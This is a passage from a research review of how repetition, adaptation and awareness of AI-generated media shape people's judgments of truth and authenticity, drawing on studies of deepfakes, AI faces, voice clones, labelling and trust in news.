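The gain had shrunk by over 40% after a day and by about four-fifths after a month, although what remained was still statistically reliable. This was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data and would have published the result either way. That matters in a field where 96% of studies report a significant effect, according to a review that Ye and colleagues cite.

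The decline is also a problem for the idea that people discount ease when they know where it comes from. Participants should have been most aware of the repetition in the first test, yet the effect was largest then.

In the larger of their two experiments, Hassan and Barber showed 57 people statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a sitting of about an hour. A week later, the participants rated how true the statements seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, those seen once averaged 4.26, and those seen 27 times averaged 4.87, so half of the gain came from a single earlier showing. Beyond nine showings there was no reliable increase. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic, which fits better than a straight line, but the gains level off even sooner than a logarithmic curve would. One drawn through the first two averages would pass 6, the top of the scale, at about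 13 showings.

Someone spreading a false claim therefore gains most from people having seen it once before, and very little from a thirtieth showing. Heavy repetition can also lower trust in the speaker. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment with a newspaper interview that contained the same claim up to seven times. Readers who saw the claim more often were more likely to think the speaker was trying to persuade them, so they trusted the speaker less, which offset some of the gain in belief.

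People also differ a good deal in how strongly repetition affects them. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 truth judgments in two experiments with 113 and 430 participants, each with five sessions over 33 days. The effect ranged from practically absent to large and was fairly stable for each person. No participant consistently judged repeated claims to be less true than new ones.

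### Real and AI-generated images

Some of the same researchers have since extended the method to pictures. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed participants real photographs and AI-generated images, then asked them to rate the credibility of some of these images mixed with new ones. According to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, participants judged whether each image depicted a real object or event.

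Participants found images they had seen before more credible than new ones, whether the images were real or AI-generated. The effect varied little from image to image and held across different kinds of picture, so a few unusual images cannot have produced it.

In signal detection terms, a similar rise in belief for real and generated images looks like a change in criterion, where people become more inclined to call an image "real" if they have seen it before, but their ability to tell the two kinds apart (d′) changes little. Seeing an image again also gives people another chance to notice flaws, which should have lowered belief in the generated images only. Any such effect was too weak to cancel the gain from repetition.

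The question in this experiment does not clearly separate authenticity from credibility. A generated picture of the Eiffel Tower shows a real object, even though no camera took the picture. Participants may have become surer that the object exists without becoming surer that the picture is a photograph. Asking them directly whether a camera took the picture would show which judgment changed.

The gain was larger among sceptical participants, meaning those who generally gave images low credibility ratings. Tel Aviv University suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. Another possibility is that people who already rate new images near the top of the scale have little room to go higher. Either way, general suspicion did not protect people from the effect.

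The university also calls the result a "mere exposure effect", but that term usually means that people come to like neutral things more as they encounter them more often. Liking and seeming real could be connected, since a picture that people like may also look more real to them. Grinfeld and colleagues leave the mechanism for pictures open. They compared old and new images rather than following people's judgments over weeks. If pictures behave like trivia statements, much of the effect of one viewing would fade within days.

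### Political deepfakes seen twice

Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues got a different result with video. They ran their experiment in 2021 and published it as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), they surveyed over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. They randomly assigned participants to watch a genuine political address or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

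Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, and a second viewing did not make them more believable. But viewers thought less of the politicians afterwards, and among Americans a second viewing lowered opinions further. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, mainly because opponents already thought poorly of them. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, but it may fade more slowly in a real campaign, where people would encounter the clip and arguments about it for much longer.

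Repetition thus changed people's feelings about the politician but not their beliefs about the video. A test that measured only judgments of authenticity would have missed this harm.

A large survey seems to support the opposite conclusion about belief. *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (Ahmed, Bee and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had already seen a viral deepfake with people seeing it for the first time. The 8,070 participants came from eight countries, and the deepfakes showed Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise (NTU Singapore, *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims*, 2025). Those who had seen a clip before were more likely to believe its claim, especially if they relied on social media for news.

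The survey is much weaker evidence about repetition than either experiment, although the university's headline attributes the result to repetition. The researchers did not decide who saw the clips beforehand. People who come across viral deepfakes may be readier to believe such claims anyway, and some may wrongly remember having seen a video because its claim sounds familiar.

### Why the two experiments may differ

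Plausibility is the most likely reason. Researchers who use trivia usually pick statements people are unsure about, while Hameleers and his colleagues wrote speeches that contradicted what the public knew of the two politicians. Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes absurd claims more believable. Hassan and Barber cite a study in which it did, even for "The earth is a perfect square", but Ye and colleagues list extremely implausible statements among the cases where the effect is unreliable.

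Both could be right. Suppose that repetition moves people's impression of any claim by 0.37 standard deviations towards "true". Acceptance would rise from 50% to 64% for a plausible claim, but only from 1% to about 2.5% for an absurd one, a change too small for most experiments to detect. Repetition could therefore shift people's impression of an absurd deepfake just as much, while barely changing their ratings.

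Prior knowledge alone explains less, because repetition makes people more likely to believe even statements that contradict what they know, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. But readers may not bother to recall what they know about leopards, whereas they would immediately remember Pelosi's view of the riot.

Plausibility may also determine whether viewers think about authenticity at all. Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber, in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, analysed written answers from 601 people about three political deepfakes. People who distrusted the plausible one mostly did so because they thought the politician was insincere. They seem to have doubted the speaker more than the recording. If so, a plausible deepfake could benefit from repetition as Grinfeld's images did.

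Image quality could matter too. The 2021 deepfakes had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so a second viewing gave people another chance to notice something wrong. Political stakes probably also weaken the effect, because viewers expect politicians to try to persuade them. The small effect for headlines is consistent with this, although Ye and colleagues note that researchers often did not select those headlines for ambiguity.

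The procedure may also have played a part. Studies with several waves often ask for the same ratings each time. If participants rated the deepfake's believability after the first viewing, this alone could have reduced the effect of repetition, as it does for statements. Ye and colleagues report that this protection wears off after about two days, roughly the gap between the first two surveys. The study also used only one deepfake per country, and its failure to find a gain in belief for two far-fetched clips is weak evidence about deepfakes in general.

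### Whether the effect spreads to new items

The repetition effect applies to the item people have seen before, and a reworded claim can count as the same item. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 when the second statement kept the meaning but changed the wording, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition. The difference was not reliable, and only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording. The effect does seem to require the same meaning, however. Research that Ye and colleagues cite found that two statements do not reinforce each other if they mention the same things but connect them in conflicting ways.

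This matters for generated text because a chatbot can word one false claim in fifty different ways, and a reader who sees several of them is in effect seeing the same claim again. The visual equivalent would be several generated pictures of one invented event. Grinfeld and colleagues repeated the same images, so their result does not establish whether a new picture of a familiar scene would also seem more real.

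None of these experiments shows that the effect carries over to new AI images that share only a style with earlier ones. The usual design could not detect this, because researchers measure the repetition effect by comparing repeated items with new ones, and anything that made both equally more believable would cancel out. Detecting it would require a second group that first looked only at photographs and then rated the same new AI images.

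The month-long experiment by Henderson and colleagues partly tests whether reading many statements makes people more believing in general. Ratings of new statements stayed between 4.12 and 4.14 in all four sessions, so participants did not become more believing as they went on. However, they gave the first of those ratings after reading the initial 64 statements, and there was no comparison group that had read none.

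Things other than repetition can also make something easier to take in. If a clear font can make a statement seem truer this way, a familiar visual style might still make a new picture slightly more believable.

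## How exposure changes what looks and sounds normal

Repetition makes a particular picture or claim more believable, but most of the AI faces and voices people encounter are new to them. Past exposure can affect judgments of new items only if it changes something more general, such as a person's sense of what a normal face looks like. Vision researchers call this kind of change "adaptation" and studied it long before AI-generated faces existed.

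### The stretched-face experiments

After people look at a tilted line for a while, a vertical line seems to lean the other way. *Visual adaptation and face perception* (Webster and MacLeod, 2011) reviews experiments that found the same effect with faces. In the best-known experiment, Webster and MacLin stretched or compressed photographs of faces around a point on the nose. After people had looked at a stretched face, the original photograph seemed compressed, and a slightly stretched version looked most like the original.

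The usual explanation is that people perceive each face by comparing it with a stored norm at the centre of face-space. Looking at stretched faces moves the norm towards them, so an ordinary face looks compressed by comparison.

Viewing a distorted face can shift how distorted later faces look by 30% or more of the distortion viewed, and a few seconds of viewing can be enough. The effect is strongest when people view and judge the same face, but much of it carries over to other people's faces. The effect also occurs with skin texture. Ageing changes the texture of a face more than its shape, and viewing such changes can make other faces look older or younger than they are.

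### What this predicts for AI faces

Many AI faces have smooth, even skin. If people adapt to it, they should begin to see AI skin as normal and real skin, with its pores and blotches, as wrong.

A simple calculation suggests that exposure is unlikely to make AI skin look more normal than real skin. Suppose real skin is at 0 on a scale of smoothness, AI skin is at 1, and a viewer's norm starts at 0. If exposure moves the norm to 0.3, real skin will look 0.3 units too rough, while AI skin will still look 0.7 units too smooth. AI skin will look more normal only if the norm moves past 0.5. That would take a lot of exposure, because people also keep seeing real faces, which should pull the norm back.

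The effect on authenticity judgments depends on what viewers take as a sign of AI. If they look for smoothness, every face will seem rougher than before exposure, and they will answer "real" more often for both real and AI faces. This would raise the criterion c and leave d′ unchanged. If they look for any departure from normal, they will accept more AI faces as real and reject more real ones, which would lower d′.

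Some evidence supports the second possibility. Webster and MacLeod describe experiments in which people judged whether a picture could be a photograph of a real face or was too distorted. After people adapted to a distorted face, the range of pictures they accepted shifted towards that distortion. But they were judging whether such a face could exist, which is easier than judging whether a plausible face came from a generator.

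### Blurred and sharpened celebrities

In *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the prediction about skin. They were interested in the beauty filters common on social media, so they used photographs altered in Photoshop, not AI-generated faces. But these filters often smooth the skin, as image generators tend to do.

Each of the four experiments had 48 participants in three groups of 16. One group saw photographs of celebrities with the skin heavily blurred, another saw them with the skin heavily sharpened, and a control group saw the originals. The eyes, mouth and hair were left unaltered. Faces appeared 360 times for two to four seconds each, which adds up to about 18 minutes of viewing in a session of roughly an hour.

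To measure the effect, the researchers showed participants pairs of pictures for 1.5 seconds. One picture was an original photograph and the other was a slightly blurred or sharpened copy. Participants chose the one they thought was the original, based on how they remembered the celebrity from the media. The published scores can be converted into the share of pairs in which people chose the sharper picture. Someone who always identified the original would choose the sharper picture half the time.

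| Delay between viewing and choice | After blurred faces | After unaltered faces | After sharpened faces | Blurred vs sharpened (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 77% | 89% | 93% | 1.14 |
| 300 ms, viewed faces upside down | 83% | 86% | 93% | 0.94 |
| 3 seconds | 78% | 83% | 90% | 0.85 |
| 5 minutes | 70% | 79% | 83% | 0.84 |

People who had viewed blurred faces chose the sharper picture less often, as adaptation predicts. These effects are large by the usual standards. People's group accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 12% to 15% in the others.

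Every group still preferred the sharper picture, even when it was the altered one. Viewing blurred faces weakened this preference but did not make blurred skin look normal. Buerling and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made faces look more realistic and easier to recognise. The preference was so strong that viewing sharpened faces could hardly increase it, so the small difference between the sharpened and control groups is weak evidence about whether people adapt to sharpening.

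A fall in preference from 89% to 77% could also mean either that the norm had moved or that blurred faces had made people worse at noticing small differences in sharpness, since guessing would bring the figure towards 50%. Nobody took the test before the viewing phase, so the experiments compare groups and do not track changes in individuals. In the first experiment, scores varied about four times as much in the blurred group as in the other two, which suggests that the blurred faces affected some people strongly and others barely.

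The effect generalised, which is the most relevant result for AI media. It was not reliably weaker when the test used a new photograph of the same celebrity, or a celebrity the participant had not seen in the viewing phase. Repetition experiments have not shown this kind of transfer.

Buerling and colleagues report that the effect was absent after three seconds and infer that adaptation to filters follows an uneven course over time, but the data don't really support this. The overall difference between the groups narrowly missed significance at three seconds (p = 0.052) and narrowly reached it at five minutes (p = 0.041). The gap between the blurred and sharpened groups was nearly the same at both delays, at 12 and 13 percentage points. The five-minute experiment also used a different procedure, in which participants viewed all the faces, read a geography text and then made all their choices.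 A similar effect at both delays, measured noisily, would explain these results.

The researchers doubt that the filters changed people's memory of faces as such, because upside-down faces still produced an effect, even though turning a face upside down disrupts the way people normally recognise it. They think people mostly adapted to general properties of the pictures, such as the contrast at edges. This might make adaptation more important for AI images, because a change in how sharp people expect pictures to look could also affect judgments of landscapes or animals, though the experiments did not include either.

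The blurring that participants viewed was also deliberately extreme, while the skin in a good AI portrait differs only slightly from real skin. If the norm shifts in proportion to the difference, AI portraits would have a much smaller effect. But people may see such portraits for years, and some kinds of adaptation to faces can last. Buerling and colleagues cite experiments in which viewing famous faces with an altered distance between the eyes and mouth still affected judgments up to a week later.

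### Human voices beside clones

What people hear alongside a voice can also affect how real it sounds. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 recordings of human speakers with two kinds of synthetic voice from the company ElevenLabs. The generic voices matched the speakers only in gender, accent and rough age, while the clones used about four minutes of recordings to imitate each speaker.

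Three groups of 50 people in the UK each heard a different mixture of human and AI-generated voices in a single session of up to 40 minutes. They heard one sentence per voice and decided whether the voice was human or AI-generated. The table gives the share of voices they called human, and the last column averages across all the voices.

| Voices in the session | Human voices | Generic AI voices | Clones | All voices |
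|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | 41% | – | 61% |
| Human and clones | 62% | – | 58% | 60% |
| All three | 72% | 39% | 70% | 60% |

Listeners called the clones human slightly less often than the real recordings, a difference that could be due to chance, so the clones were not hyperreal as a group. Some individual clones, however, sounded more real than the speakers they imitated. Listeners could hardly tell clones from real recordings, with a d′ of 0.10 in the session with clones alone, compared with 1.30 in the session with generic voices. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the human speakers sound less human than usual.

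Listeners also rated generic voices as less real than human voices but slightly more trustworthy (57.9 against 53.8 on a 100-point scale). Diffusion faces had shown the same pattern.

The human recordings were the same in all three sessions, yet listeners called 19% of them AI when the other voices were generic and 38% when the other voices were clones. Listeners gave about 60% "human" answers in every session, whatever the mixture, so when the AI voices were harder to spot, more of the "AI" answers fell on real people. The increase may therefore reflect listeners keeping to a rough quota, rather than good clones making real people sound fake.

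Ratings of how real each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, fit this explanation quite well. Human voices averaged 64.0 when heard with generic voices, 57.6 with clones, and 63.8 with both. Having some obviously artificial voices for comparison seems to have mattered more than hearing clones. If hearing clones had made human voices sound less real, their rating should have stayed low in the session with all three kinds.

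Lavan and colleagues call this a context effect. They compared groups who heard different mixtures of voices, but did not test whether anyone heard human voices differently afterwards. Adaptation may have contributed, because a human voice could sound especially human after a run of artificial ones, but the design cannot separate adaptation from how people distribute their answers. The effect also makes studies harder to compare, because the share of real voices that people call fake depends partly on which fakes the researchers chose.

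### People used to artificial faces

Because researchers can't easily assign people to years of exposure, they can instead compare people who already differ in it. *Using computer-generated faces in experimental psychology* (Di Natale, La Rocca and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 people who said they encountered realistic digital characters more than once a week, for example in video games, with 55 who said they did so less than once a month or never. The test faces came from 3D modelling software, so they looked more like game characters than like the output of a current image generator.

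On a scale from 1 (artificial) to 7 (human), frequent viewers rated the more realistic computer faces 3.09 on average, and infrequent viewers rated them 2.48. The two groups rated real faces almost identically, at 6.01 and 5.99. This looks more like growing familiarity with computer faces alongside real ones than a shift in frequent viewers' norm towards digital characters. Such a shift should have made real faces look a little less human to them, and the scale left room for lower ratings.

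Practice may also help people tell artificial faces apart, much as people are usually better at recognising faces from the ethnic groups they see most. In a memory test with 33 other participants, frequent viewers were better at recognising the least realistic computer faces (a d′ of 1.69 against 1.04, where d′ measures how well people distinguished faces they had seen from new ones). The difference was not reliable for the more realistic computer faces. This is weak evidence that exposure caused the advantage, because only nine of these participants were frequent viewers and people who play a lot of video games may differ from others in other ways.

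AI-generated faces may seem familiar even to people who have never seen them before. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people rated the attractiveness of 32 faces, half of them AI-generated. They then saw pairs of faces and tried to pick the one they had seen before. They were right 72.9% of the time when that face was AI-generated and 66.6% when it was real. The researchers conclude that people recognise AI faces better.

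The advantage for AI faces seems to come less from better memory than from a tendency to feel that an AI face is one already seen. When both faces in a pair were real, participants correctly picked the face they had seen before 74.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% when both were AI-generated. The advantage came entirely from mixed pairs, where participants were right 79.8% of the time if the face they had seen before was the AI one and 58.2% if it was the real one. They therefore picked the AI face in about 61% of mixed pairs, although it was the right answer in only half. Sulimani and colleagues suggest that AI faces resemble one another, so people mistake a new one for one they have seen.

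Familiar things tend to seem more believable, so a false sense of familiarity might make a new AI face seem more authentic the first time someone sees it. The experiment did not test this directly. When participants later sorted the faces they had studied into real and AI-generated, they were right about 65% of the time and showed no bias towards either answer. Sulimani and colleagues suggest that seeing the faces for a third time may have helped people notice useful cues, which would mean that exposure improved their judgment. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the faces only once, so it is hard to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of the generator chosen.

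### Learning a bias from AI output

Adaptation changes how things look, but people can also learn from AI output what the right answer is supposed to be. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed participants sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but an earlier group had answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

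Fifty new participants then did the same task with the network over 300 trials. They gave their own answer to each set before seeing the network's, so they could not copy it. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. The share did not rise among participants who saw other people's answers instead. It reached only 55% among participants who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person. The network's consistency and its label as an AI both seem to have increased its influence.

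In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with a program that overestimated this by 25 points on average, their own estimates rose by about 2 points, and by about 5 points in a longer follow-up. An accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased program changed people's judgments as much as the accurate one did, but participants thought it had influenced them less.

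The last experiment is closest to ordinary exposure, because participants only looked at pictures. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for portraits of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Before and after viewing these portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, participants looked at six photographs of men and women of different races and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before viewing the portraits and 38.2% after. In a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the rate was 28.4% before and 27.3% after.

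These experiments changed people's judgments of emotion, motion and who is likely to hold a certain job, but none tested judgments of whether a picture was real. A similar experiment on authenticity could have people judge photographs alongside a detector that labels too many of them fake, then test them on new pictures without the detector. It would also need a later test to measure how long the learned bias lasts, which Glickman and Sharot did not do.

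## How contact with AI media makes people doubt real media

Seeing AI media can change people's judgments by changing how many fakes they expect, without changing how anything looks to them. Someone who has just scrolled past ten generated clips has reason to suspect the eleventh, even if it looks ordinary.

In 2020, communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama and found that it left more people uncertain than deceived. Those who felt uncertain reported less trust in news on social media. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of the evidence, lists the experiment among those in which deepfakes harmed beliefs about authentic information. However, Vaccari and Chadwick could not randomly assign people to feel uncertain, so the link may only show that people who already distrusted social media were more willing to say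 they were unsure.

### How expecting fakes leads to rejecting real items

Signal detection theory shows how far an expectation should move a viewer's cut-off. Suppose a viewer expects a share p of items to be AI-generated and considers both kinds of error equally bad. The viewer will make the fewest errors with the criterion

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who expects half the items to be fake should have a c of 0. Expecting fewer fakes makes c positive, a lean towards "real", and expecting more makes it negative. These are the results for a viewer with a d′ of 1:

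| Expected share of fakes | Best c | Real items called AI | AI items called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.20 | under 1% | 4% |
| 30% | +0.85 | 9% | 36% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 70% | −0.85 | 64% | 91% |

The viewer's skill is the same in every row, but the share of real items rejected rises from almost none to nearly two-thirds.

Expectations matter more as fakes improve, because the formula divides by d′. If a viewer with a d′ of only 0.5 expected 70% of items to be fake instead of 30%, the share of real items they rejected would rise from 3% to 93%. Real people shift less than this. In perception experiments, they usually move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough, and hardly anyone scrolling through a feed has a percentage in mind.

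Rejecting more real items can be rational. If 70% of the items really are fake, the last row of the table gives the fewest errors. It becomes a mistake when people who are used to a place full of fakes expect just as many in a place with few. Comments from users of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated videos, suggest that suspicion can spread in this way. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes users who had begun to doubt the people around them as well as the videos. "Half these profiles look generated," one wrote. These comments don't show how common this doubt is.

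Just telling people to expect fakes can lead them to mistake many real photographs for fakes. Dolan (2025), in *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Dominique Makowski and colleagues showed 150 people 109 photographs of real faces. The researchers then falsely told participants that about half of the faces were AI-generated and showed them the photographs again. Participants judged 44% of the faces fake, close to the share they had been led to expect. Their views on how realistic AI images can be did not significantly affect their judgments. Because there was no comparison group without the false instruction, the experiment can't show how many faces people would have doubted anyway.

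Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, ran five experiments with 2,215 participants and found that the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones. This is consistent with the account above, which predicts a change in c (how readily people call something fake) but not in d′ (how well they tell real from fake). People may also not notice how many fakes they are seeing unless someone tells them.

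### Doubt after labelled AI videos

Eitan Wolf and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested the effect of contact most directly, in *seeing is not believing*. The 100 participants watched either AI-generated or human-made videos, then more human-made ones. Although the AI videos were clearly labeled, people who watched them first doubted the later videos more and were less confident in their judgments. They also reported more disruption to their perception and felt less socially connected.

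Knowing that AI videos exist and having just seen some was enough to cause the doubt. The AI videos were labeled, so the doubt cannot have come from people discovering they had been fooled.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. If the groups were equal, each had about 50 people, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of more than about half a standard deviation. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The experiment also covered only a single session, and Wolf and colleagues published it as an extended abstract, a short conference format often used for early results.

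Participants may also have been guessing the purpose of the study. People who have just watched several AI videos in an experiment may reasonably suspect that the next ones are AI too, without becoming more suspicious of the evening news. Testing the same people a day later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, would help to distinguish this guessing from a broader doubt about real media.

Hearing about AI may also raise doubt a little. For *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues recruited 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce political disinformation, others watched one about using the same tools for art, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine and four AI-generated news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had happened.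 This is a judgment of credibility rather than of whether the picture was AI-generated, since a generated picture can illustrate a real event.

The disinformation video raised the odds of answering that an event had not happened by 16%, or about four percentage points. The increase was similar for genuine and false news, and participants became no better at telling the two apart, as measured by d′. General doubt would produce this pattern. The average response bias, c, was −0.07 in the control group and −0.22 after the disinformation video, where negative values mean a lean towards answering "false".

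The evidence for this effect is weak. When Tulin and colleagues compared c across the groups, the differences were not significant (p = 0.12). The significant result (p = 0.019) comes from an analysis of individual answers that seems to treat one person's eight answers as if they came from eight people, which makes an effect look more certain than it is. The art video produced a smaller increase in doubt, but it didn't differ reliably from either the disinformation video or no video. People who said they were unfamiliar with generative AI were also more likely to call news false than those who knew it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if contact with AI always increased doubt, although these groups differ in other ways too.

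Doubt can also make people believe less of what a video shows without changing whether they judge it to be real. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) describes three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it did make them less likely to think the person was guilty. Researchers who asked only whether the video was real would have missed this effect.

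Labelling some AI images can make unlabelled images slightly more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label. People who had seen labels rated the unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations more authentic than people who had seen none did, probably because they assumed anything fake would have a label.

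This doesn't directly contradict the result from Wolf and colleagues. All of Pawelczyk's groups saw the same AI images, so the experiment measured the effect of labels, not of contact with AI. Labelled and unlabelled posts also appeared in the same feed, where people seemed to take a missing label as a sign that a post was real. Both results could hold on one platform if AI clips make people more suspicious in general and labels make them somewhat less suspicious of unlabelled posts.

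### Less trust in a newspaper, but more visits

In a large field experiment, doubt about what is real drew readers toward a newspaper they already trusted, though it might be expected to drive people away from the news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, and reported it in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two short, randomly assigned quizzes. Some saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The rest saw real pictures and had to say which countries the pictures came from.

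Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers (left, right, both or none). In the country quiz, they got 88% right. The AI quiz took a little over four minutes, and the researchers then asked readers about disinformation and trust.

After the AI quiz, concern about disinformation was 0.3 standard deviations higher, and trust in news was about 0.1 standard deviations lower on an index of six outlets and platforms. Trust fell slightly for all six, from *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the public broadcasters to TikTok, according to the July 2026 results from Campante and colleagues. The quiz gave readers no reason to think that *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had published fakes, so the fall looks like general doubt. Readers in the control group rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.91 out of 3, and the AI quiz lowered this by only 0.02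 points.

The researchers could also track about 6,000 of these readers on the newspaper's website. In the first three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited 2.5% more often than the control group. The difference then shrank, and after five days it was no longer reliable. But five months later, the share of the quiz group who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher, or only about 35 more subscribers in a group of 3,000. This amounts to about a third fewer cancellations because few people cancelled in either group.

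Campante and colleagues explain how trust in a news source can fall while its use rises by treating each source as a noisy signal of what is happening. AI adds noise to every source, but a good newsroom can check pictures and keep some of it out. Suppose the noise is 1 for a newspaper and 2 for a social media feed, and AI adds 0.5 to the newspaper and 2 to the feed. The newspaper's noise rises to 1.5, so readers are right to trust it less. But the feed's noise rises to 4, so the newspaper's advantage over the feed grows from 1 to 2.5, and readers have more reason to choose the newspaper.

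Some of the details fit this explanation. Readers who found the AI quiz hard became more concerned than those who found it easy. In the control group, finding the quiz hard made no difference to visits or subscriptions, so frustration with a difficult quiz probably didn't bring people back. But readers may have become more loyal because they appreciated their newspaper's warning, rather than because of their doubts. The amount they said they would pay for news did not change. The result may also not extend to people without a news source they trust, since they have none to turn to when other sources look doubtful.

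The doubt may not last. In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no lasting effect on concern or trust. The survey was precise enough to rule out a rise in concern close to the original 0.3 standard deviations, but not a fall in trust as small as the original fall.

The team has also completed *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), a registered trial with about 150,000 subscribers. The team emailed one group an article and quiz about spotting deepfake videos, emailed a second group a different article, and sent the third group no email. The registry entry lists no results.

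### Doubting a newspaper's own photograph

Doubt seems to hurt a news outlet more when readers suspect its own pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, asked 2,870 UK adults to read an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw the original agency photograph and others a closely matched AI version. Of those shown the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those shown the unlabelled AI version, so readers could not tell the two apart. Crediting the photographer lowered the share who doubted the real picture only to 42.9%.

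People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the site's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. That is a large difference, since only 36.5% of readers wanted the newsletter when the photograph appeared without a credit. But the researchers could randomly assign only the picture, not people's beliefs about it. They asked about the picture after people had decided on the newsletter, and readers who disliked the article may have been more willing to call its photograph fake.

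The 47.2% figure probably also overstates how many people doubted the photograph as they read. The question raised the possibility of AI and allowed only "yes" or "no", so many people who had not considered it would have had to guess.

### When people lean towards "fake" and when towards "real"

Several studies report that people have become too quick to judge media as AI-generated. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reports an "AI attribution bias" among 1,800 participants who judged political images that had circulated on social media. Half of the images were AI-generated, but participants called 58.8% of all the images AI. They correctly identified 81.8% of the AI images and 64.1% of the authentic ones, which means they mistook more than a third of the authentic images for AI.

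Casu, Guarnera and Zangara (2025) use the term "impostor bias" for a general scepticism that comes from knowing what AI can do. They tested 746 people with five versions of a questionnaire, and accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5%, close to guessing. Their evidence for the bias is that participants consistently expressed more doubt about AI-generated images. But doubting AI images more than real ones is a sign that participants could tell them apart, however weakly. Evidence of a general scepticism would have to show that awareness of AI raises doubt about real images.

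Other studies find that people lean towards "real". In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised about 80% of real images, but only 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of AI images of more specialised scenes. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, found almost no lean in a much larger web experiment, where people were right about 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. This table compares these results with two from earlier sections. Most of the values of c are calculated from the overall percentages:

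| Study | Items | Real items called AI | AI items called AI | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* | Political images | 36% | 82% | −0.27 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Pictures of people | 26% | 76% | −0.03 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video clips | 36% | 57% | +0.09 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces | 26% | 57% | +0.24 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday scenes | 20% | 58% | +0.32 |
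| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Specialised scenes | 21% | 40% | +0.54 |

Participants rejected 36% of the real items in both the political image experiment and the video study by Sarfraz and colleagues, but c is clearly negative in the first and slightly positive in the second because the political fakes were much easier to spot. Across the table, the share of AI items called AI varies by about 40 points, while the share of real items called AI varies by only 16. Differences in the quality of the fakes therefore explain much of the apparent disagreement about whether people lean towards "real" or "AI". They also explain why viewers leaned towards "real" in the experiments with StyleGAN2 faces, where the fakes were very convincing. The share of real items that people reject is a better measure than c for comparing doubt about real media across studies.

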